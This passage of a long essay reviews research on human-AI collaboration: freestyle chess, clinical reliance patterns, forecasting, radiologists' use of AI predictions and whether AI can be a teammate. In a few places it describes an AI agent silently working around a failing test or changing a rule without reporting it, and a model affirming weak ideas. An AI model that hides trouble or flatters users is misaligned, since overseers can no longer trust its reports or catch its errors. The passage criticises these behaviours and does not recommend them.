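These results are the best-known evidence of synergy, and they don't fit the simple rule that a pair gains only when the person is the stronger partner. Centaur players attributed their success partly to knowing where their programs were weak, which people can hardly learn in a session of 30 trials.

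Freestyle chess tournaments were not controlled experiments, because the entrants differed in computing power and skill. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared the quality of moves in 850 freestyle performances with that in a similar number by computers from the same years. The judging program, from 2013, was stronger than those the teams had used. Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places for how often they chose the same move as the judging program, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams therefore had an advantage on some measures, but a less overwhelming one than their tournament wins suggest.

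#### A simulated partnership

To study how such an advantage changes, Shoresh and Loewenstein built an artificial centaur. They used Maia, a program trained to imitate human play, in place of a human at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

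When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 per cent and Leela 35. A much stronger chess program acting as manager raised the team's score to 48 per cent. Letting that manager think further ahead raised it only to 50, though the manager could have scored 94 per cent by playing its own moves. It may have chosen moves that only a player of its own strength could follow up. A manager that learned from game results, without seeing the suggested moves, reached 54 per cent, so knowing the two players seems to have mattered more than knowing the best chess.

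The next experiments paired Maia with progressively stronger versions of Leela. Both managers' teams still beat Leela playing alone at the first step, but neither did at the next two. An "oracle" that could simulate the teammates and the opponent, which no real team has, achieved considerable gains even with the most unequal team. It chose Maia sparingly, which suggests that a few important moves accounted for much of the benefit. Maia could still help the team, but the managers could no longer tell when to choose it.

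#### Does human help still add anything?

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine chess tournaments. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi's (2026) summary in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, ordinary chess ability predicts results less well once strong programs take part, and skill at selecting and tuning the programs matters more. They argue that a person who overrules a far stronger program on a particular move is much more likely to make it worse than better, but may still contribute by setting objectives or choosing the tools.

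The most recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use any program. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes Edwards's win in the 32nd world championship. In 2017 he had beaten the Russian champion with a prepared move that programs had missed because it initially seemed to lose a piece. In the later world final, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship, played before computers mattered, had twelve more wins than losses.

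Edwards still saw a role for people in planning long manoeuvres that programs miss. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he recommended aiming for fixed pawn structures even when the program rates the position as exactly equal. He also warned players against following their own preferences, since his favourite defence with Black had become risky. In one game from the final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. The next stage of the plan would have taken more than the 50 moves allowed without a capture or pawn move, so he tried something else and drew.

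By August 2026 even such narrow wins had become hard to find. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) recorded that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th world final had finished, all as draws, though some of the unfinished games may yet produce a winner. A run of draws would be expected if the people add nothing, but also if every team plays too well to lose. Distinguishing between these explanations would require entering the same programs without their human partners. Until somebody does, there is little evidence that people still improve the moves at this level, but also no direct proof that they don't.

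### What the averages leave out

Neither meta-analysis measures how a programmer's own ability changes when she works with a copilot in a shop for three years rather than in a laboratory for an hour. Measured augmentation can even rise because she has become worse at the job, without any improvement in the pair's performance. Suppose she scores 60 alone and 70 with the system. If her unaided score later falls to 55 while the joint score stays at 70, measured augmentation rises from ten points to fifteen.

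AI can also improve how people perform without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues in which four elite grandmasters performed better on their own after studying ideas extracted from the program AlphaZero. Comparing human-AI pairs with people working alone would have missed this gain, because it appears in the person's unaided score.

Most people also choose when to use AI, but participants in experiments usually don't. Imagine that a system improves a writer's work by ten points on six tasks out of ten and harms it by ten points on the other four. If an experiment requires her to use it on all ten, her average gain is two points. If she uses it only where it helps, her average gain is six. But she might use it for the tasks she finds tedious, which could be the ones it does badly. The average in the meta-analyses could therefore be too low or too high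 for people who decide for themselves, depending on how well they choose.

A single score can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues mention radiology and bail decisions, where a rare mistake may do extreme harm. A hospital might reasonably keep a doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches an occasional disastrous error. Standardising results has a similar problem, since saving time and writing a better story may both give a g of 0.5 without being equally valuable.

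The averages leave out some joint work. The 2024 review excluded tasks that a person or an AI system could not do alone, where the two may depend on each other most. Both reviews also required a numerical measure of performance. This would exclude the retired nurse's choir app unless a researcher invented a score for it, and she might not agree with that score. The same is true of the work of a painter who changes her mind about what the picture should be while making it.

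## Why joint decisions often fall short of the better partner

A doctor who works with an AI system and ends up less accurate than the system alone must have overturned its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Average accuracy doesn't show how often she did each. To count them, a researcher needs the correct answer, the system's answer, the doctor's answer before she saw the system's, and her final decision. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi use such counts to work out when a pair achieves synergy, and apply the result to seven clinical studies.

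### Eight patterns of reliance

Campagner and colleagues code each case with three digits, which show whether the person, the AI system and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). In a case coded 101, the doctor was right, the AI system was wrong and the doctor kept her answer. Every question has two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture, so partners who are both wrong have given the same answer. The table lists the eight patterns with the counts from two of the studies.

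| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 2,933 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 15 |
| 101 | Only the person right, decision follows the person | 202 | 494 |
| 100 | Only the person right, decision follows the AI | 21 | 141 |
| 011 | Only the AI right, decision follows the AI | 46 | 174 |
| 010 | Only the AI right, decision follows the person | 238 | 345 |
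| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 52 |
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 182 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 4,336 |

The partners disagree in the four middle rows. *Human correction* means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI system, the AI system is more often wrong than right:

Pr(101) > Pr(010)

*Algorithmic correction* means that when the final decision follows the AI system against the person, the person is more often wrong than right:

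Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Suppose the final decision always follows an answer both partners share, so 110 and 001 never occur. Campagner and colleagues prove that the pair then achieves synergy if and only if both kinds of correction hold. When the partners agree, the pair does exactly as well as either of them. Compared with the AI system alone, the pair gains a right answer in every 101 case and loses one in every 010 case. Compared with the person alone, it gains one in every 011 case and loses one in every 100 case.

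Doctors do sometimes abandon a shared answer, and the general condition, Theorem 4 in the paper, allows for this. To derive it, write out how often each party is right:

- Pair: Pr(001) + Pr(011) + Pr(101) + Pr(111)
- AI system: Pr(010) + Pr(011) + Pr(110) + Pr(111)
- Person: Pr(100) + Pr(101) + Pr(110) + Pr(111)

Subtracting the AI system's accuracy, and then the person's, from the pair's gives:

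Pair − AI system = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

Pair − person = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

Synergy requires both differences to be positive, so the margin of human correction and the margin of algorithmic correction must each exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001), the net accuracy lost by abandoning answers the human and the AI share. This condition follows from subtraction alone, so it holds in any study with two possible answers, whatever caused the errors. It shows where joint decisions lose accuracy, but it doesn't explain why they do.

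### Two clinical studies

In the knee study, twelve radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans, then saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. The radiologists alone were right 1,181 times (76 per cent), the system alone 1,242 times (80 per cent) and the pair 1,196 times (77 per cent). With the system's help, the radiologists gave 15 more right answers than they had on their own, but 46 fewer than the system alone. Overrides account for 36 of those 46, because the radiologists corrected the system 202 times but overruled it when it was right 238 times. The other ten were lost when radiologists changed an answer on which they and the system had agreed.

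The pair could have done much better. At least one partner was right in 1,465 cases, or 95 per cent, so a radiologist who settled every disagreement correctly would have far outperformed either partner alone.

The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements, including 202 of the 223 in which they were right. In all four studies without synergy, doctors kept their own answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements. They corrected the AI system often enough, but they also kept too many wrong answers of their own. Campagner and colleagues describe failures like this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it, but that seems inconsistent with their own counts. The procedure may have encouraged doctors to keep their answers, since someone who has just committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it.

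In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors judged 30 cases from endoscopic examinations. The doctors alone were right 3,583 times (83 per cent), the AI system alone 3,467 times (80 per cent) and the two together 3,653 times (84 per cent). The pair showed synergy, with 70 more correct decisions than the doctors alone and 186 more than the system alone. When doctors overrode the system, they were right 494 times and wrong 345 times, and when they conceded to it, the change helped 174 times and harmed 141 times.

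Concessions account for only 33 of the 70 right answers gained over the doctors alone. The other 37 are the net gain from cases in which the doctors changed an answer that they and the system had agreed on, 52 times from wrong to right and 15 times from right to wrong. The system's answer was also wrong in those 52 cases, so the doctors can't have copied the right one from it. They may simply have benefited from looking again. Comparing the pair with doctors who took a second look without AI would show how much of the gain was due to the system.

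Synergy is different from appropriate reliance, which means following the AI system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. In the colitis study, the pair achieved synergy even though the doctors followed the system in just 174 of the 519 cases where only the system was right. A person can also rely on the system appropriately more often than not and still not achieve synergy. Suppose that the AI system is right in 100 disagreements and the person in 30. If she follows the system in 60 of the 100 and keeps her answer in 20 of the 30, the pair gets 80 disagreements right, while the system alone would have got 100.

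Only three of the seven studies showed synergy: the colitis study, one on spinal X-rays and one on colorectal endoscopy. In all three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI system, though only slightly for the X-rays. This matches the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI instead of a working system, and simulated mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Both studies with a real system showed synergy, but two studies are too few to show that using a real system mattered.

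The spinal study had the largest gain, from 79 to 88 per cent, but was also the smallest. According to its description, seven orthopaedists assessed twelve images, which would make 84 decisions, but the published counts add up to 288. A larger study is needed to confirm the size of the gain.

### Why the partners' errors must differ

If both partners are wrong about the same case, neither can correct the other. If two partners are each right 80 per cent of the time and fail on the same cases, settling their disagreements can't raise their accuracy above 80 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases, so they could reach up to 96 per cent. In the knee study, both partners were wrong 83 times, compared with about 73 expected if their errors were unrelated. Their errors overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, but the radiologists still failed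 to use the differences.

Another difficulty in forecasting is that people often don't know how good an AI system is at the task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a forecaster in this position can be sure of doing better with the system's forecasts than alone, so their guarantee is about augmentation. In their basic model, each forecast combines a signal about the truth with some error. The forecaster knows how her own forecasts relate to the truth and to the system's forecasts, but she knows only a minimum for how closely the system's forecasts follow the truth.

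If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, she can always gain. She starts from her own forecast and adjusts it slightly using the part of the system's forecast that she could not have predicted from hers. If the errors tend in the same direction, she has a guaranteed gain only when

γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the two errors, δ is the smallest she considers possible between the system's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If v is a half, δ must be more than twice γ. If she forecasts better and v is only a fifth, δ must be more than five times γ. Shared errors therefore make AI help hard to justify except for people who forecast badly. If she knew exactly how the system's forecasts related to the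 truth, any new information in them would be useful, even with shared errors.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between the errors was 0.963 (1 would be a perfect correlation). When people and models predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.216. The ForecastBench correlation may be partly due to the events themselves, since all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Newer models may also make different errors.

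The researchers tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. The correlation between the two sets of errors turned negative only once, when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but the combined forecasts improved slightly, which suggests that a less accurate forecaster can be a more useful partner. The average squared error of the combined forecasts fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the statistically adjusted human forecasts alone.

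### Why a fixed rule can fail

Settling disagreements with a formula, as a hospital might do to avoid human misjudgement, carries its own risk. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider every fixed rule that turns the two partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that unless the rule practically always follows the same partner, there is some situation in which it does worse than the less accurate of the two. This holds even if both partners give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the patients to whom a partner gives a 90 per cent chance of illness, 90 per cent are ill.

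An invented example with 35 patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI system's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | ill |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | healthy |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | ill |

Both partners are calibrated. Of the 30 patients to whom the doctor gives a 90 per cent chance of illness, 27 are ill, and of the five to whom she gives 40 per cent, two are. The same is true of the AI system. If each partner diagnoses illness whenever the probability is above a half, each is right about 30 of the 35 patients. Following the more confident partner, or averaging the two probabilities, gets only 27 right, because both rules diagnose illness in the six patients on whom the partners disagree, all of whom are healthy.

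Overall accuracy can't help choose between the partners, because it is the same for both. In this example the less confident partner is right in every disagreement, so a rule of following that partner whenever the two disagree would get 33 patients right. But the probabilities alone don't reveal this pattern, and it might be reversed in another hospital. Finding it requires a record of both partners' judgments about the same patients and of those patients' outcomes.

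The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one partner decide and having the other override only obvious mistakes. In practice, this depends on people being right whenever they feel certain. Rules can also succeed when the partners' errors are independent, as in the earlier example of averaging house-price estimates, or when someone has learned from past results whom to trust on which cases.

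A doctor doesn't have to follow a fixed rule for choosing between her own judgement and the AI's. She can examine the patient or notice that the scan is blurred, and use what she finds to decide which to trust. Whether people do this well is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

### How radiologists use AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied that behaviour in 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI system did not use. The system was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

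The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists used the predictions, and their own probabilities moved towards them. They became more accurate when the predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. If the panel made the same mistake as the system, the system would appear more accurate than it was.

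Two errors of reasoning best explain the results. *Automation neglect* is giving the AI system's information too little weight relative to one's own. *Signal dependence neglect* is treating the system's prediction as independent evidence when it partly repeats what one already knows. The radiologist and the system look at the same X-ray, so their readings overlap.

Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, and that a radiologist's reading of an X-ray raises the probability to 30 per cent. The AI system also gives 30 per cent. If it has detected only what she had already seen, she should stay at 30. If she treats its figure as new evidence, she counts the same evidence twice and wrongly arrives at 62 per cent. An uncertain AI system can therefore do harm. Automation neglect, which means giving the system's evidence too little weight, could not have this effect alone, because a person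 who underweights good evidence still gains something from it.

The two errors can also offset each other. If the radiologist counts the shadow twice but gives the AI system's evidence only half its weight on a logarithmic scale, her estimate comes to 46 per cent. Training that only persuaded her to trust the system more would make her diagnosis worse.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the effects of such double-counting mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information in the system's output minus the loss from using that output badly. When the system's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak system helps. When the overlap is moderate, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, while a stronger one improves them. When the overlap is large, the person should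 never see the system's output, and either the person or the system should decide alone.

In the model, a sufficiently capable AI system does better alone in all three situations. This assumes that people never get better at using it and that the overlap stays about the same as systems improve. The second assumption would be false if the systems gained access to patients' histories.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists engaged less with the clinical history when they could see the predictions of an AI system that had no access to that history. The history also improved their assessments less. Some reduction is rational, because a more precise reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times the rational one.

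Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, as long as these errors persist, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone, and few to a radiologist using the system. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would be worth handling jointly.

Joint decisions don't all fail because of the same errors. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people who checked facts in another experiment also gave an AI system too little weight, but mainly because they overrated their own information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports more evidence of automation neglect from an experiment on how people revise their beliefs. People can give an AI system too little weight on average and still accept some of its mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance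 on mammography*, the median share of cancers that mammogram readers detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the system wrongly suggested there was nothing to find.

### Is synergy the right goal?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that people should treat synergy as evidence that a way of working is reliable, and not as a goal in itself. They have in mind a patient or a judge who must decide whether to accept a joint result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

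1. Such a person is justified in accepting the result if a reliable process produced it.
2. Past synergy is evidence of a reliable process, since it shows that the partners corrected each other's errors and that either alone would have done worse.
3. A process can be reliable without synergy, and can show synergy without being reliable.
4. So synergy supports confidence in the result but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

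Synergy, meaning that a pair outperforms its better member, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable decisions. If an AI system never makes a mistake, no pair can beat it, yet a doctor who always defers to it is following a reliable process. A person and a system who are each right 52 per cent of the time would achieve synergy if they reached 55 per cent together, but they would still be wrong too often to rely on.

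Synergy can also take more time and effort than it is worth. Ferrario and colleagues subtract the burden of working together, multiplied by a rate that the institution chooses, from the gain in accuracy. The colitis doctors gained 70 right decisions out of 4,336. If consulting the AI system had taken a minute each time, each extra right decision would have required about an hour of consultation. A hospital might consider that well worth it to avoid a dangerous misdiagnosis. In another of the paper's examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree, so further joint work brings only small gains while delaying investigations and court hearings.

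Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. If a patient knows that a clinic's joint diagnoses are right 98 per cent of the time, hearing that the AI system alone is right 97 per cent of the time barely helps her decide whether to believe hers. Her evidence of reliability is the 98 per cent. Synergy matters more to the clinic, which has to decide whether to keep both partners. Ferrario and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting synergy as only one of many indicators, alongside stability after software updates, staff training and checks on error rates in different groups of patients.

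### From yes-or-no decisions to open-ended work

Most programming and artistic work does not fit the eight patterns. Classifying a case requires the person's own answer, and a programmer who uses a copilot usually hasn't written her own version first. It also requires a single standard of right and wrong. Two correct programs may differ in every line, so it is unclear what agreement between the partners would mean, and a picture may have no correct version.

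Open-ended work also allows results that neither partner proposed. A person who realises that both partners are wrong about a yes-or-no question knows the right answer at once, but with a faulty program she knows only that she has to keep looking. The exchange itself can lead to something new, as the programmer's conversation about vouchers did when it changed which orders the shop delivered free. A framework that covers only who was right would miss this. Moehring also told Krass that research on generative AI lacks the benchmark that he and his colleagues used for radiologists, a calculation of how an ideal reasoner would combine the evidence. Without such a benchmark, it is harder to tell whether people are using a system badly or the system has little to offer.

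The framework fits better where open-ended work ends in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a suggestion or merge a pull request. A reviewer can reject a bad change or a good one, much as a radiologist can override a wrong answer or a right one. A team could count both kinds of rejection if it later learned which changes were sound, but it rarely learns this about the changes it rejected. Correctly rejecting a bad fix also leaves the original bug unfixed.

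Double-counting is also a risk in programming, though none of these experiments tested it there. Suppose an agent misreads the issue about free delivery and bases both its fix and its tests on the misreading, so all the tests pass. A reviewer who takes them as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as the radiologist who counted the same shadow twice. She would get better evidence from a test that a colleague wrote from the shop's delivery policy before seeing the agent's code.

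## Whether an AI system can be a teammate

The colleague who writes that extra test is the reviewer's teammate in the ordinary sense. He wants the same result she does, he knows which part of the checking is his, and he will tell her if he can't finish it. Many researchers now call AI systems teammates too. Whether the word fits matters in practice, because people rely on a teammate for things they wouldn't expect of a tool, such as speaking up when a plan is going wrong.

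### What makes a group a team

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). They started from a standard definition, in which the members of a team share a goal, have particular roles and depend on one another to reach the goal. Passengers on a bus may all want to get to the terminus, but they aren't a team, because they don't depend on one another to get there.

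The philosopher Michael Bratman asked what people must intend in order to act together. In *Shared Intention* (1993), he proposed that two people share an intention to paint a house, for example, when three things are true:

1. Each intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

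The second condition excludes two people who both intend to paint the house together if one insists on painting it all red and the other all blue. It also excludes two gangsters who each intend that they go to New York together, but plan to do so by locking the other in the boot of a car. In an earlier paper, Bratman also required a commitment to mutual support for cooperation. By that standard, two singers who perform a duet perfectly have not cooperated if each had resolved not to help the other if she lost her place.

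*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) draws similar conditions from research on how people coordinate. People who work jointly enter into a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, even if their own short-term goals suffer, and to repair misunderstandings. Anyone who drops out has to signal it. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on his emergency lights to warn others that he is no longer predictable. Partners must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and they must work to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. In one Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still called one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether that person had noticed it.

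Klein and colleagues used these requirements to derive ten challenges for designers of software agents and robots. These systems should keep to the Basic Compact, form adequate models of what their partners are doing, behave predictably, take direction, and make their status and intentions obvious. They should also interpret people's signals, negotiate goals, treat plans as open to revision, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

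Some of these demands conflict. A system that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and one that reports everything wastes the operator's attention, which it should protect. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft with ice on its wings. The automation compensates for the uneven lift and alerts the crew only when it is close to its limit, so they take over too late or unprepared. An alarm with a fixed threshold is a poor remedy because it usually goes off too early or too late.

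### A code-completion tool, a chatbot and an agent

The programmer's three ways of fixing the free-delivery bug, with inline suggestions, a chat or an agent, provide a test.

| Condition | Code completion | Chatbot | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | No | As far as she states it | As far as the issue states it |
| Interdependent roles | No, she can finish without it | Sometimes | Yes, it writes and she reviews |
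| Mutual predictability | Partly, as suggestions are short | Weak | Weak |
| Common ground | The nearby code | The conversation so far | The issue and the project's files |
| Commitment to mutual support | No | No, though it helps when asked | No, though it may report trouble |

Code completion is clearly a tool. The chatbot is more like a teammate than the table suggests, because the conversation about vouchers changed the goal, which is roughly what Klein and colleagues mean by negotiating goals. But the chatbot will not contact the user the next day to raise a new problem.

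The agent has the most clearly interdependent role and, while it works, the least contact with its partner. If it changes the voucher rule without mentioning it, its plan and hers no longer fit together, and the mismatch goes unnoticed. A human colleague with Bratman's kind of intention would be trying to keep the plans compatible, so he would ask. A designer could make an agent ask too, but whether that would give it a shared intention depends on what an intention is. If an intention is a state that guides planning, Bratman's conditions don't in principle exclude a machine. Someone who thinks only conscious beings can have intentions will deny that the agent has one, however well it coordinates.

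Mutual support is also missing on the human side. The programmer can cancel the agent's work halfway through without explanation, and nobody would say she had let it down.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, they expected future agents to participate as a young child or a novice does, taking language too literally and missing nuances. Current language models handle nuance far better, but an agent that silently works around a failing test still hides trouble, as an autopilot does when it silently compensates for ice on a wing.

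### The dispute over the word

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to machines, rejected the comparison in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that team members need to trust one another. For example, good teammates put the group's needs ahead of their own, which a machine with no needs of its own cannot do. Groom and Nass wanted designers to look for ways robots could complement people instead of resembling them.

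The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects mainly to the effects of the word "teammate". In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that it encourages designers to imitate people instead of giving users better controls, and that it hides who is in charge. He prefers "supertools". If the agent's voucher rule overcharges several thousand customers, saying that "the team" made a mistake assigns part of the blame to the agent, which cannot be held accountable.

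Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that it describes a way of coordinating and does not imply that the machine is a person. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) required only that users can see what the system is doing and will do next, and can redirect it easily. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that interdependence is central to making machines less like tools and more like teammates. A team does not have to be a group of equals either. The National Academies assumed that a person would be in charge.

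The example of a mountain rescuer and her search dog shows that the two objections are separate. The dog has needs of its own and may put up with cold and hunger to keep searching, so Groom and Nass's worry applies less to it, but nobody holds it responsible if it misses a casualty. People call the pair a team and still know who is in charge, which suggests that the word alone does little harm when everyone understands the partner's limits, though fewer people understand the limits of a fluent language model.

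The reply gives designers something they can test, but it also narrows the disagreement. Shneiderman, Christoffersen and Woods all want systems that people can see into and control. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether people who regard a system as a teammate supervise it worse, which is an empirical question.

### The pilot and the co-pilot

"Copilot" is a more modest word than "teammate" because it ranks the AI system below the user. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, defend it as a metaphor for how people should work with AI. Both work for Microsoft, which sells products called Copilot. In their model, the user is the pilot, who makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's tasks and has ultimate responsibility. The AI system has a well-defined supporting role in which it contributes skills the pilot lacks, helps monitor the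 situation and takes over tasks when needed. They assume that only the pilot understands the whole flight.

Sellen and Horvitz draw four warnings from aviation, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*:

- **Vigilance.** People are bad at watching for rare events. In a classic study, even highly motivated observers struggled to keep their attention up for more than about half an hour.
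- **Takeover.** Someone who has not been following events is badly placed to step in. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet.
- **Skill.** Pilots who rarely fly by hand lose the abilities they need when the automation fails.
- **Trust.** Early autopilots led to automation bias, in which pilots accepted the machine's output blindly or did nothing until it prompted them.

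They recommend keeping users active, showing them how uncertain the system is and making the hierarchy clear. Sometimes the machine should monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. They admit that human oversight doesn't always improve results. They argue for putting the person in charge partly because it makes clear who is accountable.

The analogy has several weak points. Most of the warnings concern autopilots rather than human co-pilots. A human co-pilot is a qualified pilot who could land the aircraft if the captain collapsed, and who also risks dying in a crash. A code-completion tool has no comparable competence and doesn't share the risk.

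Sellen and Horvitz's main example of a human crew, the 1977 Tenerife air disaster, complicates their advice about hierarchy. Investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the KLM captain. A good co-pilot sometimes has to object, so an AI system that tends to agree with its user makes a poor one.

The metaphor also assumes that the pilot can fly. The retired nurse decides what her choir app should do, but she can't check the AI's work, so she is more like a passenger. The programmer who assigns an issue to an agent is absent for most of the work. The supporting role that Sellen and Horvitz describe suits inline suggestions much better than it suits an agent that plans and carries out the whole job.

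### Three experiments

Researchers who study teams distinguish taskwork (the job itself) from teamwork (the planning, coordination and mutual care that allow people to do the job together). An experiment that scores only the finished product can't measure the two separately.

#### New products at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could replace some of the benefits of a human partner. Between May and July 2024, professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The published version covers 791 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without a system based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Every pair combined a commercial specialist with one from research and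 development. Expert judges rated the 550 proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality compared with people alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Individuals with AI also produced a more even mix of technical and commercial ideas, whereas specialists without it mostly proposed ideas from their own field. Those with AI also felt more enthusiastic afterwards. Companies expect all of these benefits from teams.

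Dell'Acqua and colleagues also try to estimate how much of the gain came from replacing a colleague. AI raised the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations but that of pairs by only about 0.15. They reason that AI should have helped both equally if it only made people better at the job, so roughly 60 per cent of the individual gain may reflect functions that a human partner would have provided. They call this split indicative, but it deserves even less weight because a rough calculation from the published figures shows that the gap between the two gains could be due to chance.

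One result suggests that the AI system lacked something a human colleague provides. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that a language model affirms ideas that a human partner would have objected to. People with AI still finished with a better idea on average, because they had better ideas to choose from.

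The experiment shows that AI can match the output of a two-person team. But the researchers define a workplace team as people who share some interdependency and responsibility for tasks and results, and nothing they measured shows that the AI system shared responsibility. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text from the system, while others took none and may have used it only for brainstorming or checking. The human teams were also not very established, since most partners hardly knew each other and met by video for a day.

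#### Pairs making advertisements

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recorded teams as they worked. In October 2024, they gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired 1,258 of them with an AI agent and the other 976 with another person, without telling them which. The agent used GPT-4o and could write messages, edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones with DALL-E 3, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. The software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act, so it didn't have to wait for instructions.

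People working with an agent each produced 50 per cent more advertisements than people working with another person, but two people together produced more than one person with an agent. Independent raters scored the human-AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. The human-AI pairs' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Both groups' advertisements performed about equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report.

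No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether the agent augmented anybody. People paired with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people paired with a human, but made 73 per cent fewer direct edits. More of their messages concerned the task, and fewer were friendly or emotional. They told the agent what to do, whereas human partners apologised for delays and talked through their disagreements. Ju and Aral describe the coordination as more directive than mutual. The agent was directable in Klein and colleagues' sense, but people negotiated little with it.

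Friendly conversation was associated with higher output when people worked with each other, but not when a person worked with an agent. With an agent, focusing on the task was associated with better text and pictures, but made little difference to the number of advertisements. The published coefficients imply that a person who sent only task messages would have produced about half an advertisement more than one who sent none, when the average was around six.

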